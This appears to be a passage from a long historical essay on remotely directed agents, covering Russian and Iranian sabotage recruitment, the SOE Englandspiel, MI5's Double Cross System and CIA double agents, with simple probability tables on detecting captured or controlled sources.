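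The first job often looked routine. A man from Rishon LeZion began with paid online "projects" and, prosecutors say, ended up filming the street outside the home of Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister. Many recruits did not stay unaware for long but carried on anyway. Prosecutors say two boys aged 14 and 16 kept working after they learned of their handler's connection to Tehran, according to Ynet. This also happened before the Telegram campaign. *Four Israeli Women Arrested For Providing Intelligence To Iran*, a report from January 2022, describes women whose Facebook contact posed as an Iranian Jew. They suspected he was an Iranian operative and still sent him information for money, some of them for years.

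These recruits, like Reeves, kept going once they knew or suspected the truth, but prosecutors would seldom hear about people who stopped replying after the first odd request.

Handlers can be deceived too, and hiring strangers because they are poor and unscrupulous makes this more likely. In March 2026 prosecutors charged two brothers from Jerusalem with using ChatGPT and other AI tools to invent military documents, which they sold to an Iranian agent for more than 100,000 shekels, according to OECD's *Israeli Brothers Used AI to Fabricate Military Intelligence for Iranian Agent* (2026).

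### Is it worth it for the sponsor?

On cost alone, the method looks excellent. If Earl really received €5,000, Wagner paid about one three-hundredth of the £1.3 million in damage the fire caused. Even if Wagner had paid nine other recruits the same amount and they had done nothing, it would have spent only €50,000, still a small fraction of the damage.

Many of the known operations also succeed. UNITED24 Media reports that the first ICCT and GLOBSEC study found 110 incidents up to July 2025. Of these, 89 (81%) succeeded and authorities foiled 21. The success rate was roughly 11% for the remotely directed jihadist plots that Dass counted, but burning a shed or painting a wall is much easier than killing a crowd. The 81% is also probably too high, because attempts that failed unnoticed aren't counted.

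Russia has not achieved its aim of stopping European help for Ukraine, according to the IISS study as reported in *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). The London fire forced two firms to move and frightened their staff, which is a real harm but a small one in a war. The recruits are easy to trace, at least in the cases that reach court, because they film themselves, keep their messages and talk to their friends.

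Russia's more dangerous operations seem to depend less on strangers. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up a railway line in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the broken section. They had entered the country for the attack and left for Belarus immediately afterwards. One of them reportedly had a long-standing relationship with Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed attack on a factory in Ukraine. He presumably knew whom he was working for. The semi-skilled group in the IISS study also fits this pattern. The institute now warns of a possible mass-casualty attack, according to The News International's *Europe facing growing Russian sabotage threat as attacks surge, report warns* (2026).

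Arrests that reach no higher than the local organiser do little to hinder the sponsor. European police have been better at breaking up individual plots than the networks behind them, and an intermediary in Russia can advertise again the next day. The recruits bear most of the punishment. In the London case, six young men received long sentences while the people behind Privet Bot remained out of reach.

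Being identified has consequences for Russia, but so far it has been willing to accept them. On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives turned up near a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. Associated Press' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026) reports that Germany publicly blamed Russia four weeks later, closed the Russian consulate in Bonn and cancelled the agreement for Russia's cultural centre in Berlin. Investigators had named two suspects by mid-September, according to The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected European accusations of hybrid war that month.

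Some suspicion may even help Russia, since a fire frightens Ukraine's supporters more if they think Russia ordered it. Russia needs enough doubt to dispute its involvement, and it needs its officers to stay out of foreign prisons. Unwitting recruits are enough for both. A sponsor that could not survive being identified would need recruits who could reveal much less, and it could not leave a Telegram account advertising to half a million people.

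## The Englandspiel and the problem of knowing who is sending

The Iranian handler who bought invented documents from two brothers in Jerusalem had little except their messages to judge them by. Anyone who directs people from a distance has this problem, and an enemy who captures an agent can exploit it. During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organised sabotage in occupied Europe, exchanged messages for well over a year with Dutch agents who were in German prisons. It also kept parachuting in new agents, and the Germans met them as they landed. The Dutch call the affair the Englandspiel, or "England game".

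### Lauwers's sixteenth letter

SOE dropped Huub Lauwers, a radio operator, and Thijs Taconis, a saboteur, near the Dutch town of Ommen in November 1941. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, SOE sent them badly prepared, with identical clothes, silver coins that were no longer valid, and a radio that didn't work until a student found the faulty switch. A resistance officer who was helping them confided in George Ridderhof, an informer for German military intelligence, the Abwehr. Hermann Giskes, who ran Abwehr counter-espionage in the Netherlands, at first told Ridderhof to take his story to the North Pole, which is why the Germans called the operation Nordpol.

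The Germans arrested Lauwers in The Hague on 6 March 1942 and Taconis three days later. SOE had told Lauwers that if the Germans caught him, he could give up his code and even transmit for them, as long as he left out his security check. The check was a deliberate mistake in every sixteenth letter, or a multiple of sixteen. London was supposed to notice that the mistake was missing and conclude that he had been caught. The Germans knew that British operators used such checks, so Lauwers falsely told them that his was a misspelling of "stop".

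Lauwers first sent three messages he had enciphered before his arrest, with the real check in them. On 19 March he sent his first message under German direction and left the check out. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, which handled SOE's radio traffic at the time, noticed the omission and told SOE. Lauwers had included the check correctly in all 17 messages he sent as a free man. But Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed the omission on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference.

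Accounts of what happened next differ slightly. TracesOfWar says London postponed an agent whose arrival it had already announced. *De kettingreactie in het Englandspiel* (van Rietschoten, 2011), which draws on Loe de Jong's history of the Netherlands in the war, says London announced the agent on 19 March and asked for a reception party. Arnoldus Baatsen jumped on the night of 27 March. Ridderhof was waiting with the correct password, and two Dutch policemen who worked for the Germans arrested Baatsen. He died at the Mauthausen concentration camp on 7 September 1944, according to the list of agents in *Dutch agents 1940* (Kluiters, 2008).

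Lauwers then refused to keep transmitting until Giskes promised again that the Germans would not execute the agents. Lauwers also suspected that London had understood his warning and was deceiving the Germans in turn, as Britain was doing with captured German agents at home. He couldn't find out, because London could hardly acknowledge a secret distress signal on a radio the Germans controlled, and its replies would have looked much the same either way.

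Lauwers later said that he had also worked the word "caught" into his transmissions, split into "cau" and "ght". De Jong thought this could easily have been missed, because one group of staff copied the letters, another deciphered them, and neither paid much attention to the procedural signals and padding where he had hidden the word. The British burned the telegrams after the war, so Lauwers's account is the only evidence for this. The evidence for the missing checks is better, since a later head of the Dutch section confirmed in 1945 that messages had arrived without them.

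### Why SOE ignored a missing check

*Het England Spiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) reproduces the British Foreign Office's explanation of the system of checks, prepared for Dutch investigators in 1949. Each agent had a "bluff" check and a "true" one. Under interrogation, he could reveal the bluff check. His captors would be satisfied because it kept appearing in his messages, but London would see that the true check was missing.

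A missing true check is good evidence of capture only if free agents nearly always include it. According to the Foreign Office, they didn't, because many messages from the Netherlands arrived garbled and many agents forgot their instructions. It also said SOE had learned from experience elsewhere that a missing check was not decisive. The claim that agents forgot is a little suspect, because it suited the Foreign Office to blame them, and Lauwers told the Dutch inquiry that SOE's instructors had put great emphasis on the checks.

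An invented example shows how false alarms can make a good signal seem useless. Suppose SOE has 100 operators and the enemy controls five of them. The captured operators always omit the true check, and garbling or forgetfulness removes it from 30% of the free operators' messages. If everyone sends one message, SOE can expect 33.5 messages without the true check, and only five, or about 15%, will come from captives. If SOE breaks contact whenever the check is missing, it will abandon nearly six free agents for every captive. Staff who see this every week will presumably stop worrying about missing checks.

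A series of missing checks is much stronger evidence, especially from a careful operator. Lauwers had included his check 17 times out of 17. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which puts his rate of omission at 1 in 19, or about 5%. With the same starting odds of capture, the probabilities are:

| Missing checks in a row | Chance of capture, typical operator | Chance of capture, operator with Lauwers's record |
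|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 95% |
| 3 | 66% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 96% | Almost 100% |

The table assumes that a free operator's omissions are independent. They wouldn't be for an operator who had never understood the system, since he would omit the check every time, but Lauwers had shown that he understood it. According to TracesOfWar, SOE investigated each missing check separately and did not track an agent's checks over time, so it never saw the pattern.

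MI6 took its own operators' security checks seriously. When the Germans made MI6 operator Willem van der Reyden transmit for them in early 1942, he left out his check, and MI6 broke contact.

SOE not only ignored missing checks but also alerted the Germans to them. In May 1942 the Germans arrested a second SOE operator, Han Jordaan, and sent a message on his line without his check. SOE replied that he should teach the new operator to use a check and not forget his own. Lashmar and Staerck (1998), in *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents*, who read the SOE files released that year, quote a message of this kind: "You ought to use your security checks." The Germans now knew that Jordaan was withholding his check, and he had little choice but to reveal it, so they could include it in his later messages.

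### Each arrival brought another radio

London's own instructions had led the Germans to Jordaan. In late April SOE radioed Taconis, telling him to go to a cigar shop in Haarlem and ask for another agent. Taconis had been in prison for seven weeks, and one of the Dutch policemen went in his place, posing as a member of the resistance. Within two weeks the Germans had used this lead to arrest six SOE agents who had still been free, including Jordaan.

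After that, SOE announced new arrivals over the captured radios, and the Germans helped choose the landing grounds. By Van Rietschoten's count, the Germans gained their third radio line when two agents landed at the end of May with a radio and codes for a man already in prison. SOE told the same two agents to recruit a local operator and dropped a radio for him, which a German policeman operated. Operators who landed in June brought the fifth and sixth lines, and the eighteenth came in May 1943.

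SOE had ordered the agents to follow the reception party's instructions. The Dutch policemen chatted with them, asked for their pistols and contact addresses, and then handcuffed them. Joseph Schreieder of the German security police told each prisoner that someone in London had betrayed him. Schreieder could describe the prisoner's instructors and even the colour of a classroom wall, because earlier prisoners had told him about them. Many prisoners concluded there was nothing left to protect and gave him more details, which he used on the next arrivals.

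The Germans also had to show London results. In August 1942 SOE ordered Taconis's group to attack a radio station at Kootwijk that communicated with German submarines. The Germans fired blanks for a few minutes, put a report in the Dutch newspapers and told London that the attackers had run into a minefield. Blizard replied that Taconis had won a British decoration. A year later, the Germans blew up an old barge full of wrecked aircraft in Rotterdam and reported it as the sinking of a valuable cargo.

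The Germans found it harder to explain why no agents came home. London repeatedly asked for the return of George Jambroes, whom it had sent to organise a secret army. Giskes first replied that Jambroes was indispensable, then reported that he had died in an invented gunfight. Jambroes's successor supposedly disappeared on his journey home in the summer of 1943.

The sources give different totals for the damage:

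| | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SOE agents who fell into German hands | 51 | Becker and Becker |
| Agents SOE sent up to October 1943 | 56, of whom the Germans met 43 on landing and 8 survived | Lashmar and Staerck |
| Radio lines the Germans gained | 18 | van Rietschoten |
| Supplies dropped | 570 containers, with about 15 tonnes of explosives, 2,300 pistols and 75 transmitters | TracesOfWar |
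| British aircraft lost | 11, or 12 with 83 men | Lashmar and Staerck; TracesOfWar |

The number of agents depends partly on the definition. Van Rietschoten compares one list of 61 names with another of 73, which includes MI6 agents and people who were only indirectly involved. His count of 18 radio lines may also be one too high, because it includes the line of an MI6 agent, Peter Niermeyer. TracesOfWar says MI6 broke contact on that line as soon as his security check was missing.

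The supply figures are the least certain. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964) compares an Abwehr summary with Schreieder's memoirs and finds that they differ widely on the weapons and ammunition captured. De Jong put the deaths at 130, a figure that evidently includes members of the resistance whom the Germans found through the Englandspiel.

### A password broadcast from London

One of those resistance groups was the Dienst Wim, a spy network that worked with SOE's Belgian section. In 1943 London told one of its imprisoned agents to collect intelligence from an engineer named Juten in the south of the Netherlands. The Germans sent an informer, Anton van der Waals, but they had deciphered the password wrongly and Juten became suspicious. He asked London to broadcast a new phrase on Radio Oranje, the station of the Dutch government in exile.

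This was a sensible precaution, since an ordinary informer could not tell the station what to say. But Giskes passed the request to London over a captured radio, and on 27 May Radio Oranje broadcast the phrase, about someone keeping the fire warm. The Germans went on to arrest much of the network.

Juten's test proved that his visitor could get a message to London, but not that London knew whom it was dealing with. The Germans used the same method to win over people around the socialist leader Koos Vorrink, and TracesOfWar attributes more than 150 arrests to that deception.

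### Messages without mistakes

Leo Marks, who joined SOE's coding office in mid-1942, became suspicious of the Dutch messages because they contained too few mistakes. Englandspiel.eu's *Secret services*, which draws on his memoir, reports that messages from all but one agent in the Netherlands were almost always perfect. Agents in other countries often enciphered messages in a hurry and in fear of arrest, and part of Marks's job was to recover the ones that nobody could read. A German cipher clerk at a desk was under much less pressure and so would make fewer mistakes.

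The Dutch section told Marks not to worry, saying it had its own ways of checking its agents. He wrote a report on his suspicions, and in March 1943 his superiors questioned him about it and asked who else knew.

Marks also tested the agents by sending a message so badly enciphered that only a trained codebreaker could read it (Malcher, 2021, *Dutch Resistance 1941-43*). A real agent would have asked London to repeat it, but nobody did. In July 1943 a British operator ended a transmission with "HH", short for "Heil Hitler", the usual German sign-off, and immediately got "HH" back. These tests were harder to defeat than a security check because the Germans had to react on the spot to something no prisoner could have warned them about.

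Marks published his memoir in 1998, more than fifty years after the events, and it portrays him very favorably, so its details call for some caution. But SOE's own post-mortem supports his main complaint. According to Lashmar and Staerck, it found that serious doubts had arisen as early as July 1942, that the head of the section had ignored them, and that nobody had tested them properly.

The "HH" test came too late to save the agents sent to build the secret army, the last of whom had landed in May. Mattheus de Bruyne, the Dutch colonel who supplied SOE with recruits, had by then refused to provide more, partly because none had returned. The Royal Air Force also had reason for concern, since it was losing more than 10% of the aircraft on these flights, when 1 to 3% was normal.

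### Warnings from the prison

The Germans held most of the agents in a former seminary at Haaren. In April 1943 one of them, Pieter Dourlein, tapped a warning in Morse code on the heating pipes to a naval officer in a cell below. A prison doctor carried it out, and four more people relayed it to a British vice-consul in Geneva. In June, London received another warning from Dourlein that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists. When SOE investigated, it mostly questioned whether the source was reliable.

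Dourlein and another agent, Johan Ubbink, escaped from Haaren on the night of 29 August 1943 and reached Switzerland in November. Giskes had already told London, over one of the captured radios, that the Gestapo had turned them into double agents. The two agents arrived in London on 1 February 1944. By then SOE accepted that something had gone badly wrong in the Netherlands, but British officers still suspected the men who had reported it. In May the British put them in Brixton prison, where they stayed until mid-June.

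London's messages had meanwhile become so empty that the Germans realised the game was over. On 1 April 1944 Giskes sent a mocking farewell to "Messrs Blunt, Bingham and Successors Ltd". Blunt was Blizard's code name, and Seymour Bingham had succeeded him as head of the Dutch section. Giskes complained that London was trying to do business in the Netherlands without its "sole agents" and promised future visitors "the same care and result" as before.

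According to TracesOfWar, he sent this on all ten remaining lines at once. Giskes's own memo from that month, cited in the CIA note, is better evidence. It records one transmission on 1 April, another on 3 April and part of a third on 4 April, after which London refused further contact.

### Incompetence, tunnel vision or sacrifice

In 1949 Ivo Mallet, a Foreign Office official, listed four possible explanations: treason, a deliberate plan to destroy the Dutch agents, a sacrifice of agents to build up Schreieder as a British double agent, and stupidity, laziness or carelessness at SOE. He thought the last was the least unlikely.

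The Dutch parliamentary inquiry, led by Leendert Donker, reached much the same conclusion in 1950, finding serious mistakes but no treason. It had questioned more than 200 Dutch witnesses about the secret services, so its judgement of the Dutch side was well founded, but its evidence from Britain was weaker. Becker and Becker show that the Foreign Office tried to keep away witnesses who might damage the services' reputation, and briefed the ones it invited. British officials helped Donker partly because they feared that a refusal would suggest something worse than incompetence. Blizard, who had made the first decisions, refused to testify.

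Much of the suspicion of treason fell on Bingham. Schreieder had told prisoners that Bingham was the traitor, but after the war he said he had invented this to break their resistance.

Wolters's doctoral thesis, *Dossier Nordpol. Het Englandspiel onder de loep* (University of Amsterdam, 2003), makes the most careful case that Britain deliberately sacrificed the agents. He argues that MI6 and the committee that ran Britain's double agents knew about Lauwers's arrest, kept this from the Dutch section, and used the captured radios to mislead the Germans about an invasion and keep German troops in the west. If he is right, the missing checks, the reckless reception parties and London's refusal to listen were part of a plan.

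Becker and Becker reply that Wolters cannot point to a single established fact for this. The dates also fit poorly, because the Allies did not choose where to invade until 1943, when the game had been running for about a year. In June 1943 MI6 passed on news of the parachutists' arrests, and the warning reached SOE, which is odd if MI6 wanted to keep the Dutch section ignorant. The missing telegrams mean that Wolters's theory cannot be ruled out completely, but their absence is not evidence for it.

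M. R. D. Foot, who wrote the official history of SOE in the Low Countries, blamed good German police work and incompetence in London. Englandspiel.eu's *The Game* quotes his 2001 view that "it just happened". A conversation with Foot persuaded Pieter Hans Hoets, a Dutch lawyer who had written in favour of the sacrifice theory, to give it up.

Incompetence is a better explanation for the first mistake than for more than a year of them. Hugh van der Mandele, a retired economist who has written about the affair, suggests that psychologists would call this "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred line of thought. He notes that SOE's Dutch section was not the only one to miss signs that the enemy had captured its radios. In its 1949 explanation, the Foreign Office similarly described people who run secret operations as psychologically resistant to the idea that the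 enemy has their agent.

SOE also had a strong motive to believe good news, because its rivals in Whitehall twice came close to having it abolished or absorbed. In October 1943, after the warnings from Haaren, it sent two more men to the Continent with orders to contact a trusted helper called George van Vliet. Van Vliet was really Ridderhof, the informer who had helped the Germans catch Lauwers.

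### Many radios with one author

Keeping agents unknown to one another stops them from betraying each other, but it also stops them from warning each other. SOE's agents depended on London for news of the rest of the network, and London got that news over radios that the Germans controlled. A new arrival couldn't know that the man who was supposed to meet him had been in prison for months.

An agent with a separate link to London could notice that something was wrong. Schreieder testified that Aart Alblas, an MI6 agent with his own radio, reported in 1942 that a man had parachuted in and never reached his contact address. The missing man was evidently Jambroes. The Germans were reading Alblas's messages. They left him free for a few days to see whether news of the Englandspiel was leaking out, and arrested him on 16 July. Bingham later said he had known nothing of Alblas's telegram.

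Giskes drafted the messages on all the captured radio lines, so their agreement proved nothing. The growing number of lines must still have been reassuring in London, since a dozen operators independently reporting progress would have been good evidence of it. Moscow had endangered the Red Orchestra by sharing couriers and radio operators between networks. SOE made a similar mistake when it sent Taconis to the cigar shop, but it did more damage by using the same few radios to announce agents, arrange supplies, confirm passwords and ask whether everything was all right.

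Most of the evidence that something was wrong came from outside those radios: the aircraft losses, the agents who never returned and the notes smuggled out of Haaren. SOE eventually began looking for such evidence itself. In September 1943 Bingham dropped an agent, unannounced, over northern France to find out what was happening in the Netherlands. He spent a few weeks there but did not get a clear picture. In April 1944, under Bingham's successor, SOE dropped five Dutch agents "blind", with nobody on the ground to meet them.

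## The Double Cross System and the problem of checking agents' reports

While the Germans were running SOE's radios in the Netherlands, MI5 was doing much the same to the Abwehr in Britain. John Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that approved the double agents' messages. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), he made a claim that he admitted was staggering: "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country." He wrote the book as a secret report in the summer of 1945.

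### Capture and the offer

After Germany conquered France in June 1940, it needed agents in Britain quickly to prepare for an invasion. More than 25 landed that autumn, mostly by parachute or small boat. Each usually carried about £200, enough for the month or two until the German army was supposed to arrive.

MI5 caught nearly all of them easily, partly because it already controlled Arthur Owens, who was helping to equip them. Owens, an electrical engineer code-named SNOW, had worked for both British and German intelligence before the war. The police detained him when war broke out, and he told them where he had hidden his German transmitter. The British set it up in his cell at Wandsworth Prison, and he called Hamburg from there. The Abwehr later forged the parachutists' identity cards from details Owens had sent, so the cards exposed them as spies.

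A captured spy could save his life by working for MI5, but MI5 could use him only if it caught him before he reported to Germany, understood his code and kept his arrest quiet. A spy named Jacobs broke his ankle on landing in January 1941, and so many people heard about it that MI5 could not use him. Britain executed him that August. MI5 opposed most executions, since even a spy who couldn't transmit could answer questions, but Masterman thought a few were necessary because the Germans would have become suspicious if all their agents had landed safely.

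Gösta Caroli (SUMMER), who landed in September 1940, told MI5 about a friend who was due to follow him, partly in return for a promise to spare the friend's life. The friend, Wulf Schmidt (TATE), also changed sides and exchanged messages with Hamburg from October 1940 until the day before the city fell in May 1945. Caroli had second thoughts, and in January 1941 he half-strangled his guard and rode off on a motorcycle with a canoe tied to it, hoping to paddle to the Continent. The motorcycle broke down, which probably saved the whole scheme.

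From then on, MI5 made one case officer responsible for each agent's mood as well as his messages. The officer had to know the case well enough to say that the agent should be begging for money this week because he had claimed three weeks earlier to have only £20 left. If the Germans asked for a report on factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there and noted only what a nervous spy could have seen.

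### Giving the enemy true information

A double agent who sends only lies soon loses credibility, so somebody had to decide which true facts Britain could safely give Germany. From January 1941 this was the job of the Twenty Committee, whose name comes from the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. Officers from the armed services, MI5 and MI6 met every week until May 1945, and no message could go out without written approval. If an agent prepared a report on an airfield, the Air Ministry might cross out three-quarters of it.

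The committee also compared the agents' reports with one another. Serious contradictions would have made the Germans suspicious, but so would reports that were too alike.

An approving committee could easily be too strict. After the Normandy landings, American officers ran captured German agents in France in the same way. The first was Juan Frutos, a Spaniard in Cherbourg who had spied for the Abwehr since 1935. Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* describes how the Americans' own committee withheld so much information that Frutos's messages grew longer and longer as he tried to explain why he couldn't report on troops passing through the harbour in plain sight, though the Germans still praised him.

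### Reading the Abwehr's ciphers

The agents reported to Abwehr officers in places such as Madrid and Hamburg, who often radioed the reports on to Berlin in cipher. British codebreakers could read many of these messages, so MI5 could see which reports the officers had passed on and whether Berlin believed them. It could also look for signs of spies it didn't know about. SOE had no comparable way to check its agents' reports from the Netherlands, and it dismissed even the missing security checks in their messages.

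For years MI5 still worried that undiscovered German agents were checking the reports of the ones it controlled, and Masterman later thought this had made it too cautious. But the Germans often gave a new spy the name of someone in Britain who could help in an emergency, and it was nearly always someone MI5 already ran. Dusko Popov (TRICYCLE), a Yugoslav who had volunteered to help the British, arrived with the name of Germany's best and most secret agent in Britain, who was also working for MI5. In July 1942 T. A. Robertson, who ran the double agents, reported that MI5 controlled every active network.

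### Juan Pujol and his 27 agents

Juan Pujol (GARBO), a Catalan who hated Nazism, offered his services to the British three times in 1941, and they turned him down each time. He then went to the Abwehr in Madrid and posed as a fanatically pro-Nazi official who was about to travel to London. The Abwehr trained him and sent him on his way, but he went only as far as Lisbon. There he wrote reports that he pretended were from London, using a guidebook, a reference work on the Royal Navy and some magazines. The Germans didn't notice anything odd about his claim, recounted in MI5's *Agent GARBO*, that there were men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine.

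The Germans also wasted a lot of effort on a convoy to Malta that Pujol had made up. MI5 decided that he would be more useful working with them than on his own, and smuggled him to England in April 1942.

There he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, expanded the network to 27 imaginary sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow, an indiscreet American sergeant and the leader of a group of Welsh fascists. They wrote the Germans 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words each.

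Invented agents could not run away, and MI5 could move them or get rid of them as it liked. One lived in Liverpool, where he would certainly have seen the fleet gathering for the invasion of North Africa in 1942. MI5 invented a long illness and death for him and put a death notice in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to his widow.

The Germans also paid the network's expenses. Under one arrangement, Spanish fruit merchants handed over money in England and the Germans repaid them in pesetas in Spain. According to Masterman, the Abwehr spent about £85,000 on all the double agents between 1940 and 1945. German money almost covered the cost of the system, and MI5 could use the sums to judge roughly how much the Germans trusted each agent.

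One threat to the network was Pujol's wife, Araceli, who felt trapped with their child in a small house in Harrow. The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations* reports that she tried to kill herself, and that there were fears she might expose him through her contacts with Spain.

### The message of 9 June 1944

Before the Normandy landings, the Allies tried to convince Germany that the main attack would come further north, in the Pas de Calais. They invented an army group of 150,000 men in Kent and Essex under General George Patton, and Pujol's agents reported on it bit by bit. MI5 arranged for Pujol to send a genuine warning at three in the morning on 6 June, too late to help the defenders. The German radio operator missed the appointment. Pujol complained bitterly about the negligence, and the missed warning made him look even better to the Germans.

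On 9 June Pujol sent a long message about a meeting with his agents. He said that Patton's army group had not moved, so Normandy must be a diversion to help a second landing in the Pas de Calais. He asked his handlers to pass this on urgently to the High Command. Germany kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August. In late July Pujol learned that Germany had awarded him the Iron Cross, and in December Britain gave him an MBE.

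It is hard to say how much of this the message caused. Hitler had long thought the Pas de Calais was the most likely place for a landing, and other double agents and fake radio traffic supported the same story. Pujol was mostly confirming what the Germans already believed, which is easier than changing their minds.

The second landing never came, yet the Germans didn't conclude that he had lied. Masterman had earlier expected to lose the agents who reported preparations for an invasion of Norway, but the Germans kept trusting them too. It was easier for the Germans to believe that the Allies had changed their plans, or that dummy landing craft had fooled an honest observer, than that a man had been deceiving them for years.

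### Why his handlers did not want to know

Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run his own agents, and his reputation depended on theirs. When Berlin doubted a spy, the officer who had recruited him was usually his chief defender, although he was also the person best placed to notice that something was wrong. MI5 once ran an agent badly on purpose so that the Germans would realise he was under its control and get a false idea of its methods, but they went on trusting him.

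Some German officers knew or suspected that their agents were under Allied control. The CIA's *The German Intelligence Service and the War* (2014), a declassified report from 1945, quotes one who heard, correctly, that this was true of his main source. "It was better to have a controlled agent than none at all," he replied. Another said that if he told his chief that, he would be shot for defeatism.

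Pujol's handlers in Madrid were more sincere, but they too protected their network. In 1943 he told them about a huge, imaginary arms depot in the caves at Chislehurst, in Kent. He proposed blowing it up and invited one of them to England to supervise. The handlers sent Berlin the description but left out the plan and the invitation. By early 1944 Karl-Erich Kühlenthal, the senior handler, was telling Pujol that nobody was better qualified to decide how to run the organisation.

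Masterman admitted that British case officers also became too attached to their agents. But at MI5 the heads of the section decided policy, and the Twenty Committee saw all the cases together. The Abwehr had no central office that evaluated reports, and for a long time its officers could live comfortably in neutral cities if they sent in enough reports.

### Did MI5 miss anyone?

Masterman's claim applies only to agents, and only to the period from the fall of France to the Allied return in 1944, when few people could travel between Britain and the Continent. Germany also had other sources on Britain, including aerial photographs, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies.

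The best-known exception is a Dutchman, Engelbertus Fukken, who used the name Willem ter Braak. On 3 November 1940 somebody found his parachute in a field in Buckinghamshire. The local police forgot to inform the regional security officer, and the search dwindled and ended after a few weeks. Ter Braak was living about forty miles away in Cambridge, with an identity card that contained five gross errors. He was found dead in an air-raid shelter on 1 April 1941. He had apparently shot himself when his money ran out.

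Masterman thought the spy had probably never managed to contact Germany. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)*, by a sceptical researcher, reports evidence in the file that he probably transmitted until his batteries ran low. It also questions whether he killed himself. Either way, British security did not find him for five months, and then only because he was dead, so a spy with more money might have gone undetected for longer.

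Coldspur also points out that the official historian Michael Howard was careful to write only that Britain's radio monitors had discovered no uncontrolled agents, which does not mean there were none. But some of the stories about undetected spies are clearly wrong. A 1958 book described a "Hans Schmidt" who supposedly went on transmitting from England until April 1945. His parachute jump, farm job and marriage closely match those of Wulf Schmidt, who was working for MI5.

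"Complete control" is therefore a slight exaggeration. It seems much safer to say that no uncontrolled agent in Britain sent Germany enough information to spoil the deception, since such an agent's reports would probably have appeared in the deciphered messages or in the German records the Allies captured after the war.

Even the number of double agents is uncertain. MI5 says it turned 120, while Masterman listed 39 and the writer Nigel West listed 47. MI5's figure presumably includes many short or minor cases.

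### Checking reports against other reports

The Abwehr had what economists call a principal-agent problem. It could not observe the work of the agents it hired, and they might have had different aims. An employer can often judge work by its results, but Berlin mostly had to judge a report from Britain by comparing it with other reports, which helps only if different people wrote them.

Suppose Berlin thinks a landing at Calais and one in Normandy equally likely, and that a genuine agent names the right place 70% of the time. If the agents are independent, each one who names Calais makes it more likely. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a single enemy writes all the reports and makes every one of them name the wrong place. If k agents all name Calais, the chance that they are right is

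0.9 × 0.7ᵏ / (0.9 × (0.7ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ) + 0.1)

| Agents who all name Calais | Chance they are right if certainly independent | Chance they are right if the enemy may write them all | Chance the enemy writes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 71% | 16% |
| 3 | 93% | 71% | 23% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 20% | 80% |

With even this modest suspicion, agreement stops being reassuring after about three reports. Ten genuine agents would hardly ever all agree, so when ten do, the enemy is probably writing their reports. In practice the deception would be harder to detect, because the Twenty Committee deliberately made its agents' reports differ. An agent could even support a lie by not contradicting it, as a controlled agent in Marseille did in 1945 when another in southern France exaggerated Allied troop numbers.

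Keeping agents apart makes the problem worse because they can't warn headquarters about one another, as happened in the Netherlands. Adding more agents doesn't help if the enemy catches them too. By the spring of 1945 the Americans ran 15 controlled agents in France and Germany, and the French ran others. Cowden reports that the Germans therefore believed they had enough agents behind Allied lines and concentrated on looking after them.

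The Abwehr also drew the wrong lesson from experience. Genuine agents in Allied territory stopped reporting almost at once, while controlled and imaginary ones kept reporting for years. According to the 1945 report in the CIA's files, German officers valued these agents because they had survived, but never examined why they had. The Abwehr did much better in Spain, where its own people and friendly Spanish officials could watch ships pass through the Straits of Gibraltar.

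### Paul Fidrmuc's newspapers

An agent can deceive his principal without working for an enemy. From Lisbon, Paul Fidrmuc (OSTRO) sold the Germans intelligence that he claimed he and his agents had gathered in Allied territory. The agents didn't exist, and he put the reports together from newspapers and his imagination, but the Germans rated them "correct without qualification" to the end.

Pujol had also invented reports in Lisbon, but he wanted to harm Germany, whereas Fidrmuc apparently just wanted to be paid. Fidrmuc's errors did not consistently favor either side. This made him less dangerous to Germany than Pujol but more awkward for MI5, which did not control him, because his inventions might contradict a deception or accidentally match the truth. Masterman named him as one of the few sources whose reports competed with those of the double agents.

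Some Abwehr officers invented agents, along with the agents' reports and expenses, because they saw no point in paying real spies if nobody checked whether their reports were true.

The people who used intelligence could be as protective of a source as the people who collected it. Richard Klatt, who worked for the Abwehr in Sofia, supplied fast and plentiful reports on Soviet troop movements. Otto Wagner, an able Abwehr officer, became suspicious and started an inquiry. The army's intelligence evaluators had the inquiry stopped because they considered the reports indispensable. According to the 1945 report, Klatt was more likely than not a channel for Soviet deception, perhaps without knowing it, but the report left the question open.

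### The CIA's agents in Cuba and East Germany

The CIA knew how Germany had been deceived, yet Cuba deceived it in the same way. In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and revealed that about four dozen of the agency's Cuban agents had been working for Havana. Cuban television then showed 27 of them with their CIA radios and cameras. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012) says the deception lasted almost three decades. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* gives 40 years, which can't be right because Castro came to power only in 1959.

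In an article covered by the Washington Free Beacon, Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, counted nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union, and called the result a massive intelligence failure. He argued that the Stasi controlled every CIA agent in East Germany. Markus Wolf made the same claim about the late 1980s in his memoirs.

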